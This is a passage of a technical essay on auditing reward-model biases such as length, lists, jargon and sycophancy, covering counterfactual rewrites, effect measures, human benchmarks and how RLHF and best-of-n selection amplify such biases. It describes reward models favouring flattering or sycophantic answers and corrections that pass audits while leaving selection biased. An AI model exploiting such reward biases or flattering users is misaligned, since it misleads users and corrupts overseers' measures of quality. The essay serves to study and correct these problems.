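No rewriter is needed when a program assembles the texts. In the Hong Kong experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalyse, Fong and Grimmer combined short arguments into more than 500,000 possible texts. About 4,000 respondents across two surveys each read one text and rated their support for the protesters. Nakamura and Imai found that the effect of mentioning the American commitment depended on where in the text it appeared. A reward model could score every combination, so an auditor could calculate the isolated effect at each position exactly,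 for any target distribution over those texts.

For ordinary responses, rewriting avoids the overlap problem but assumes that the rewriter changes only the target attribute. A perfect rewrite leaves c, the rest of the text, unchanged, so c has the same distribution in both versions. Off-target changes make the two distributions differ, and the estimate can then include part of the natural effect. For example, a rewriter trained on ordinary text may well make an answer more formal when it adds citations, because the two usually occur together. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* notes that bias in generated text can affect whether a transformation isolates the intended property.

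Masking offers a partial check for unintended changes. The auditor deletes the list markers from both rewrites of each response, trains a classifier to tell which version had the list, and tests it on unseen responses. If it does much better than chance, the versions differ in something besides the markers. The auditor can then read the pairs that the classifier separates most confidently and decide whether it is detecting the remains of a list or a change that the rewriter should not have made. The test will miss changes that are rare or that the classifier cannot detect.

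Rewriting also assumes that the missing version is worth scoring. Labelled responses contain no recipes without lists, perhaps because hardly anyone writes them, and a reward model may have learned little about such texts in training. The score for such a recipe still shows how the reward model behaves, but the resulting effect describes responses that users may never see.

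## Score differences, win rates and the human benchmark

An auditor who has good rewrites and has decided which responses to average over must still choose how to summarize the score differences. Using the same pairs and the same reward model, one auditor could correctly report that lists raise the average score, while another correctly reports that answers usually score higher without lists.

### Four ways to summarize the same pairs

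Suppose a reward model scores five answers to one prompt, each with and without a list. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the version with the list wins, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−D)) for a score difference of D.

| Answer | Without a list | With a list | Difference (D) | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 | +4.0 | 98% |
| B | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 | 62% |
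| C | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 38% |
| D | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| E | 4.8 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 27% |

The mean score difference is 0.5, so lists raise the reward on average. But the win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher, is only 40%. Answer A gains enough to make the mean positive, even though three of the five answers score lower with a list.

A standardized difference is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.03, so their standardized difference is 0.25. If the differences were normally distributed, this would imply a win rate of about 60%, but one large gain makes them far from normal.

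The Bradley-Terry probabilities average 53%. Applying the formula to the mean difference gives 62% instead, because the probability levels off as the gap grows. Raising answer A's score by another 10 points would increase the mean difference by 2 and leave the average probability almost unchanged.

The win rate doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If a list added 0.01 to every score, the win rate would be 100%, while the Bradley-Terry probability would be 50.2%. A win rate near 100% shows that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be tiny.

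The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, it is 62.5% if the auditor discards the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 50% if ties count as losses. Reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, but people often have no preference between them.

### Win rates from matched and random pairs

Medical researchers use win rates when an outcome has no natural unit, for example when they rank death as worse than a stroke and a stroke as worse than a hospital stay. In *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, Even and Josse (2025) describe the ideal quantity as the probability that a patient would do better with the treatment than without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for one patient, so researchers usually compare a random treated patient with a random untreated one. The two probabilities can fall on opposite sides of 50%. In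 an example from *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), the treatment wins 65% of comparisons between random patients but helps only 31% of patients.

The five answers show the same pattern. When we compare every version with a list against every version without one, lists win 16 of the 25 comparisons, or 64%. The mean difference is 0.5 under either pairing, and *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) notes that a difference in means describes both individuals and populations. An auditor with rewrites can estimate the quantity that medical researchers usually cannot, because each response can be compared with its own counterfactual.

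### Comparing reward models

Raw score differences are hard to compare across reward models because each model may use its own scale. In the samples that Reber and colleagues publish, ArmoRM's scores are around 0.1, while FsfairX gives two film reviews −7.6 and −5.2. An effect of 0.5 would be about five times the size of those ArmoRM scores but only about a fifth of the gap between the two reviews.

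In principle, reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula share a unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model by fixing the scale of the noise in people's preferences at one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned rewards approach the true ones up to an additive constant. Two reward models that had fully learned the same people's preferences would therefore give the same score difference for any pair of responses.

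Developers train reward models on different preference data, and some use formulas other than Bradley-Terry. Even for models trained with Bradley-Terry, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an additional calibration step before treating the scores as confidence. Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of 10 implies a 99.995% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so a reward model with very widely spread scores would imply near-certainty about almost every pair.

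This table shows how each measure responds to two changes that leave a reward model's rankings within each prompt intact:

| Measure | Add a different constant for each prompt | Multiply every score by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Unchanged | Ten times larger |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation of scores | Changes | Unchanged |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation of differences | Unchanged | Unchanged |
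| Win rate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bradley-Terry probability | Unchanged | Moves towards 0% or 100% |

### Which standard deviation

Reber and colleagues compare reward models using Cohen's d, a standardized difference. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that researchers use this name for several calculations. One divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores. Another, written d_z, divides it by the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the five answers, the first gives 0.33 and the second gives 0.25.

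The two can be much further apart. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, show that if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, then

standard deviation of differences = σ × √(2(1 − r)).

Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 and σ is 2. Dividing by σ gives 0.25 whatever the correlation r. With r = 0.5, d_z is also 0.25, but with r = 0.98 it is 1.25. By Cohen's conventional benchmarks, which Lakens calls arbitrary, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the same effect could count as small or very large.

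The correlation between the two versions' scores depends partly on the rewriter. A rewriter that makes few stray edits preserves most of what determines the score, so the correlation is high. Switching to a more careful rewriter can therefore increase d_z even if the mean effect stays the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation of scores avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the arbitrary constants that a reward model may add for each prompt. Suppose the five answers belonged to different prompts, and a second reward model added 10 to both scores for answers D and E. It would make the same prediction about every pair, but the standardized difference would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. Reber and colleagues do not say which standard deviation they used, so readers cannot tell which of these problems might affect their comparison of reward models.

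*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, suggests a third option. To combine several reward models, it subtracts the candidates' mean score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. An auditor could likewise divide an attribute's effect by the standard deviation of scores among ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constants then cancel, and a value of 1 means that the attribute changes a response's score by one standard deviation.

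Caldwell and Vigotsky advise interpreting effects in raw units where possible and choosing a standardized measure to suit the question. For a single reward model, the mean difference and the win rate together are usually easier to interpret than any version of d.

### From effect to bias

None of these measures alone can show that a reward model is wrong to favour an attribute, since people may favour it too. The auditor also needs a human benchmark. People can choose between two responses but don't assign rewards, so the win rate is the natural scale for comparing them with the model.

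Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 queries per attribute. For length, structure and jargon, they used short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated queries that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used queries about language processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

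GPT-4o answered each query, amplified the attribute in its answer, and then rewrote the amplified answer to remove the attribute. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the two rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged them. Three people compared each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority verdict was used. Online participants made these comparisons for four attributes, and three of the paper's authors made them for vagueness.

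Bharadwaj and colleagues' main measures are skew, the win rate of the amplified version, and miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five attributes, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Compared with people, the reward models had a clear bias towards length and jargon, and little or none towards structure on this measure. People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. Jargon had a win rate of 47.5% with the reward models but only 20.9% with people, while people preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did. The reward models' win rates alone would suggest that they were more biased towards structure than length, and nearly indifferent to jargon.

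In the paper's appendix, the instruction for removing structure is the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, both versions kept their structure, and the 89.5% result for structure would mostly reflect something else.

The estimand is close to a win-rate version of the ATU, because GPT-4o's original answers mostly lacked the attributes. Where an answer already had some of the attribute, such as a short list, the rewrite added more of it. The 60.1% therefore applies to GPT-4o padding its own answers to short questions, and the figure for shortening long answers could be quite different.

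### Why the benchmark needs the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

Using these figures as the benchmark would change both conclusions. The reward models' 47.5% for jargon would look slightly too low against 54.4%, although they chose jargon more than twice as often as people did on the rewritten pairs. Their 89.5% for structure would look 24 points too high, although people judging the same pairs had a similar preference. The 54.4% is a naive comparison because jargon in ordinary responses may accompany expertise that people value. The two sources also used different queries and different people.

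*BiasReducer*'s Arena-StyleConflict benchmark also uses people's votes on unrewritten pairs. It can show how often a reward model makes the wrong choice when people reject the longer response, but not how much people like or dislike length itself, because the two responses differ in many other ways.

The human benchmark must also average over the same kind of response as the measurement of the reward model. In the earlier example of 100 invented answers, lists are common in how-to answers and rare in opinions. If people and the reward model both prefer lists in all how-to answers and prose in all opinions, the version with a list wins 80% of the time among the 50 answers that have lists and 20% of the time among the 50 that lack them. An auditor who measured the reward model by removing lists and people by adding them would find a bias of 60 percentage points, even though the two agree on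 every pair.

### Equal win rates can hide disagreement

Even on the same pairs, equal win rates do not imply agreement. If a reward model and the human majority each choose the sycophantic version in half the pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none. In general, if people choose the version with the attribute at a rate h and the reward model at a rate m, the share of pairs on which they disagree is at least |h − m|. If their choices are unrelated, it is

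h(1 − m) + m(1 − h).

For sycophancy, the reward models' win rate was close to people's, at around half, but the models' preferences differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. If the two sets of preferences had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 50%.

This baseline matters for the other attributes too. For structure, they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs, but unrelated choices would differ on 19%, because both win rates were near 89.5%. Much of the agreement arises because both usually prefer structure. For jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, slightly above the 49% expected from unrelated choices.

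Some of the disagreement may come from the human judgements themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs without a majority for either version, then calculated how well the annotators agreed on the rest:

| Attribute | Pairs kept | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% |

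A pair counts as 1 if all three annotators agree and as two thirds if only two do, so the lowest possible score is 66.7%. Three people tossing coins would score 75%, or about 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. Agreement on length and sycophancy is no better than chance. The average is more trustworthy than the individual verdicts, because 33.7% of the 89 pairs is 30, well below half.

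Random errors in the majority vote push the measured disagreement towards 50%. If a reward model truly disagreed with people on 30% of pairs, and the majority was wrong at random on 20%, the measured disagreement would be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

The 39.4% may therefore overstate the real disagreement. Dropping ties also removes pairs in which people don't care about the attribute, and a strong preference by the reward model on those pairs could be a fault.

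Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had been given the unwanted attribute. Training against length lowered the longer version's win rate by 15.2 points, towards the human rate, but disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points (95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). For structure, where the original win rate already matched people's, training increased disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%. Average disagreement over all five attributes fell to 32.5%, mainly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon.

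### A language model as the benchmark

Human judgements are expensive, so Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the benchmark judge in their automated search. They call an attribute a bias if its mean score difference is positive but its win rate with the judge is below 50%, counting ties as half. The judge and the reward model evaluate the same rewritten pairs, which avoids comparing results on rewritten pairs with results on ordinary ones.

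However, the definition combines two scales. In the example of five answers, the mean difference is 0.5 and the win rate is 40%. A judge that agreed with the reward model on every pair would also have a win rate of 40%, so the definition would count lists as a bias despite the agreement. Also reporting the reward model's win rate would reveal the agreement.

The 50% threshold can also miss faults. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward score by 0.88 to 0.96, depending on the rewriter, while the judge's win rate was exactly 50% with all three rewriters. The phrase did not count as a bias because the win rate was not below 50%. Yet a score gap of 0.9 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 71%, which is a substantial preference for a phrase that made no difference to the judge's win rate.

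The judge's verdict can also depend on the rewriter. When rewriters added a sentence about what would change the assistant's view, the win rate was 59% with one rewriter and 33% with another. An auditor who used one rewriter's texts for the judge's verdict and another's for the reward difference would be comparing measurements of different texts.

A judge that shares the reward model's bias is a more serious problem. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language-model judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. With such a judge, sycophancy could never count as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition, however strongly the reward model favoured it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a later model and may behave differently. An auditor can check this by having people judge a sample of the same pairs for each attribute, including some the judge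 approved.

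## Choosing the estimand for the audit's question

A human benchmark shows whether people share a reward model's preference, but the auditor still has to decide which preference to measure. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the ATE, ATT and ATU to agree, and advise auditors to consider which is most relevant to their question. This table matches five common questions to the quantities that answer them. The last column gives the answers for the invented reward model that adds 2 points for a list in a how-to answer and subtracts 1 point for a list in an opinion.

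| Question | Quantity | Texts to use | List example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adding the attribute raise scores? | ATU | The chatbot's own responses that lack it | −0.4 |
| How much reward does it earn where it already occurs? | ATT | Responses that have it | 1.4 |
| Should every response have it, or none? | ATE | All responses | 0.5 |
| Is one reward model more sensitive to it than another? | The same effect for both | One common set | Depends on the second model |
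| Will training make it more common? | Naive comparison within each prompt, weighted by p(1 − p) | Several responses per prompt, written before training | +0.08/β |

### Adding, removing and requiring an attribute

Suppose a developer worries that a chatbot could raise its scores by adding lists to answers that have none. The ATU measures the effect of adding them, if the auditor averages over the chatbot's own answers. A benchmark with more how-to questions could give an estimate with the opposite sign.

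The ATU is the average effect of adding a list to every answer that lacks one. A chatbot that chose where to add lists would score higher than one that added them everywhere. In the example, adding lists to all 50 answers that lack them lowers the total score by 20 points, but adding them to only the 10 how-to answers raises it by 20. An auditor looking for ways to exploit a reward model should therefore report the ATU for each kind of answer.

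The ATT is the attribute's average effect on the score among the chatbot's responses that already have it. Multiplying the ATT by the share of responses with the attribute gives the attribute's contribution to the average score, which here is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. If the developer removed all lists before scoring, the average would fall from 2.7 to 2.0.

The ATE suits a choice between two uniform rules, such as putting a list in every answer or in none. The average score would be 2.5 under the first rule and 2.0 under the second.

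### Comparing two reward models

An auditor comparing two reward models' sensitivity to an attribute should score the same rewrites with both. Suppose a second reward model adds 0.5 points for a list in any answer. Over all 100 answers, both models have an ATE of 0.5. Over the answers with lists, the first model's effect is nearly three times the second's, and over the answers without lists, the first model's effect is negative. Using the same rewrites prevents differences between texts from being mistaken for differences between models, but the ranking still depends on which answers are included. Conditional effects show readers for which answers the ranking would change.

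Using the same rewrites for both reward models does not make the rewrite errors equal, because correcting typos may change one model's score more than the other's. The comparison still needs a second rewrite or a same-value control.

When Reber and colleagues compared FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with its NCSOFT revision, OffsetBias, RATE showed less improvement on length than the naive comparison did, and a possible new penalty for complexity. These two findings could be connected. Say the original model adds 0.6 points for length and ignores complexity, while the revised model adds 0.5 for length and subtracts 0.6 for complexity. If long answers are complex 50 percentage points more often than short ones, the naive comparison falls from 0.6 to

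0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Two thirds of the length bias seems to have disappeared, but the effect of length itself fell by only a sixth. The published comparison uses Cohen's d, so a difference in the spread of the two models' scores could also contribute to the result.

### Predicting what training will do

Reber and colleagues caution that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute will affect a language model trained with it. They see it as partly a strength that their method doesn't depend on how the reward model is used, since one reward model may serve many purposes. For an idealized form of training, however, we can derive how this sensitivity affects the trained model.

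Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x before training. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the cost of moving. If the language model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

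π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. High-scoring responses become more likely, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training increases agreement with users' false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) The derivation applies to any attribute. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have the attribute before training, m₁ the average of exp(R/β) over those responses, and m₀ the average over the others. The share after training is

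p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀],

and subtracting p gives

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

A constant added to every score for the prompt cancels, so we can measure rewards from the prompt's mean. When β is large compared with these rewards, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β. The denominator is then close to 1, and

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the attribute − mean reward without it) / β.

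The difference in brackets is the naive comparison, restricted to responses to one prompt.

In the list example, assume that nothing else that affects the reward goes with lists among responses to the same prompt. Each how-to prompt gets a list 80% of the time and each opinion prompt 20% of the time, so the changes are

how-to: 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 / β = +0.32/β,

opinion: 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1) / β = −0.16/β.

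With equal numbers of each prompt, the average share rises by 0.08/β. Training therefore makes lists more common overall, even though adding them to the answers that lack them would lower their scores by 0.4 on average. The naive comparison over the whole dataset is also a poor guide, since using its value of 2.6 in the formula with an overall share of 50% gives 0.65/β, about eight times too large.

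Under the same assumption, all these quantities average the same effects with different weights. A prompt's weight is 1 in the ATE, p in the ATT, 1 − p in the ATU and p(1 − p) in the change under training. The change under training therefore gives the most weight to prompts for which the language model writes lists about half the time. If the model already wrote lists for every how-to prompt and for no opinion prompt, the whole-dataset comparison would be 4.0, but the predicted change would be zero because no prompt would have both kinds of response to select from.

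The predicted change can also have the opposite sign from the ATE. If 90% of how-to answers and 50% of opinions had lists, the predicted change in list frequency would be +0.18/β for how-to answers and −0.25/β for opinions. Lists would become less common on average, even though the ATE is 0.5 and the ATT is 0.93.

### Attributes that spread with their companions

The within-prompt comparison is a kind of natural effect, so it includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Suppose a reward model ignores lists but adds 1 point for a safety warning. Half the responses to a prompt have lists, and 60% of those include a warning, compared with 20% of the others. A perfect rewrite audit gives an effect of zero for lists. But responses with lists score 0.4 points higher on average, so the share of lists rises by about

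0.25 × 0.4 / β = 0.1/β.

Even very strong optimization cannot raise the share of lists above 75%. The formula changes how often each response appears but not what it contains, and 75% of the responses with warnings have lists.

The rewrite effect and the within-prompt comparison inform different decisions here. The rewrite effect shows that changing how the reward model treats lists would not address the cause, while the within-prompt comparison predicts that lists will spread anyway. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase, where smallest means keeping the trained language model as close as possible to the uncorrected result. It subtracts a penalty of

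λ = β × log(m₁/m₀)

from every response with the attribute. When β is large, λ is close to the within-prompt comparison. In this example it is about 0.4, so the correction would penalize lists for the warnings that come with them.

An auditor can estimate the predicted change without rewriting responses. For each prompt, the auditor samples several responses from the language model before training, labels them for the attribute and scores them. The covariance between the label and the reward equals p(1 − p) times the within-prompt comparison, so averaging it over prompts and dividing by β gives the first-order prediction. Weighting each sampled response by exp(R/β) avoids the first-order approximation, but *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that these weights become unreliable when training favours responses that rarely appear in the sample.

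### Where the first-order result fails

The exact formula shows how quickly the approximation breaks down in the list example:

| β | How-to prompts | Opinion prompts | Average change | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.0 points | −1.6 points | +0.7 points | +0.8 points |
| 2 | +11.6 | −6.8 | +2.4 | +4.0 |
| 1 | +16.7 | −11.6 | +2.6 | +8.0 |
| 0.5 | +19.5 | −16.7 | +1.4 | +16.0 |

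As β approaches zero, every how-to answer gets a list and no opinion answer does. The overall share of answers with lists then returns to its starting value of 50%, so someone who tracked only that share would miss the change in how the language model uses lists.

The effects on the trained model's responses would also differ from those measured before training. At β = 1, the ATT rises from 1.4 to about 1.8 and the ATU falls from −0.4 to about −0.9. The effects change even though the reward model does not, so auditors need to report which version of the language model wrote the responses.

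Strong optimization can reverse the direction that mean differences predict. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores outweigh the averages. For a numerical illustration, suppose half the responses to a prompt flatter the user and all of those score 1. Of the other responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10. Flattering responses score 0.9 higher on average, and under weak optimization (β = 10) their share rises from 50% to 52%. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), the rare high-scoring responses dominate and the share of flattery falls to about 1%. Mean differences capture little of such extremes, so an auditor who expects strong optimization should also compare the highest-scoring responses with and without the attribute.

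Actual training also differs from the formula. The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a language model rewarded for lists in how-to answers may start using them elsewhere. The formula assigns zero probability to any response that had zero probability before training. Training may also stop well short of the optimum.

The scale of the rewards matters too. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so two reward models with identical rankings can move the language model by very different amounts. This prediction therefore requires raw score differences and β, and a standardized effect or a win rate is not enough.

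### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, only the ranking of the candidates matters. Let w be the probability that a random response with the attribute outscores a random response without it, for the same prompt. With two candidates and no ties, the selected response has the attribute if both do, or if only one does and it wins:

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

Subtracting p gives a change in share of p(1 − p)(2w − 1). The factor p(1 − p) appears again, but a win rate replaces the difference in means.

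The relevant win rate compares random pairs of responses, rather than each response with its own rewrite. In the earlier example of five answers, each with and without a list, the version with a list scored higher in 40% of matched pairs but 64% of random pairs. If a language model produced those ten versions equally often, best-of-two would select one with a list 57% of the time, and best-of-16 would 84% of the time. The percentage rises because the highest-scoring version has a list, and larger samples are more likely to include it.

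Shapira and colleagues tested whether mean differences predict the direction of such changes. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

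They then applied best-of-n to responses from another language model. As n grew, selection increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. This supports using within-prompt comparisons to predict the direction of the change, though not its size, even when the auditor measures them on another model's responses.

### Corrections that pass an audit

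The within-prompt comparison also explains how a correction can remove a bias from an audit's results and leave selection biased. Suppose an auditor has two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

For each prompt, the reward model gives the shorter and longer answers the same score. Over all four answers, the fitted line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words because prompt B has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but it also makes the shorter answer to each prompt score higher. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction introduces a bias toward shorter answers.

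*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar failure with a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward and length over a whole dataset and subtracts it. The experiment used 64 responses per prompt from a small language model and tested five reward models, four of them recent. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. These are the average correlations within prompts, before and after:

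| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | After | GSM8K, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

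On AlpacaEval, correction made the correlation stronger for three of the four recent reward models, which is why the abstract says that the correction reintroduced bias under best-of-n selection. All four correlations were negative after correction, so selection now tended towards short answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four became more positive. This reversal would occur if harder problems get longer but lower-scoring solutions, because subtracting a line that falls with length gives longer answers a bonus.

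The correction mostly did little practical damage. On AlpacaEval, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the responses selected after correction between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was used to select responses.

A second correction, by Fein and colleagues, estimates length bias from long and short responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models, and the judge preferred the resulting selections for four of them. For the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the judge preferred them only 46.2% of the time, even though the correlation was nearly zero. Reducing the targeted bias in the right comparison therefore doesn't guarantee better responses.

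### Side effects of a length penalty

A correction can also change attributes that it doesn't target. Suppose a developer subtracts λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. To first order, this penalty alone changes the share of any other attribute by

−p(1 − p) × λ × (mean length with the attribute − mean length without it) / β,

with length in hundreds of tokens. It therefore favours any attribute that is more common in short responses.

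Sycophancy may be one. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. At about four characters per token, a length penalty of λ = 8 would give the endorsing responses an advantage of roughly 2.5 points.

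The same paper tested length penalties by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, using four random seeds for each penalty. The trained models then answered trivia questions and stated their confidence.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
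| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the language model became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty did neither. Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while confidence rose by 4. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

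*Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and already tends to be penalized by reward models. The experiment did not test this directly, and it found no clear change in how often the language model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Abandoning a correct answer is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsing someone's behaviour, so this result doesn't settle whether a length penalty would increase endorsement.

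Scores on a fixed audit set could not have revealed these side effects, because the side effects depend on which attributes occur together in the language model's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this more generally by constructing four starting language models for which the same correction gives identical audit results, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. After training, quality improves for two of the models and declines for the other two. The proof requires an audit set that differs from what the starting model writes, as most benchmarks do.

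### What an audit should report

Readers may have questions that the auditor did not anticipate, so a single average is rarely enough. For the invented list example, a useful report would contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Full wording for adding and removing lists, with the name and version of the rewriter |
| Text source | 100 answers from the chatbot before training, half to how-to prompts and half to opinion prompts |
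| Share with lists | 80% of how-to answers, 20% of opinions |
| Removing lists | Effect of 1.4, from 50 answers |
| Adding lists | Effect of −0.4, from 50 answers |
| Conditional effects | +2 for how-to answers, −1 for opinions |
| Scale | Raw reward points; scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 for how-to answers and 0.4 for opinions |

From these entries, a reader can calculate the ATE or the effect for a chatbot that answers more how-to questions. Real audits should add confidence intervals, the average dose in each direction and the results of same-value rewrites, so readers can judge how much of the gap between 1.4 and −0.4 comes from the rewriter.

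Readers who want to predict the effects of training need to know how the share varies across prompts. An overall share of 50% could mean that the language model uses lists half the time on every prompt, or always on some prompts and never on others. The auditor can distinguish these cases only by sampling several responses to each prompt. The same samples supply the within-prompt naive comparison. The auditor should report it beside the rewrite effect, because the difference between the two shows how much the features that tend to occur with the attribute contribute to the naive comparison.

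An auditor who claims that a correction will improve a trained language model has to measure that model, or at least the responses that best-of-n selects. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, whichever bias the correction targets, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. It also recommends reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score difference, training at the same β will change the language model less, which could look as if the correction had removed a bias.
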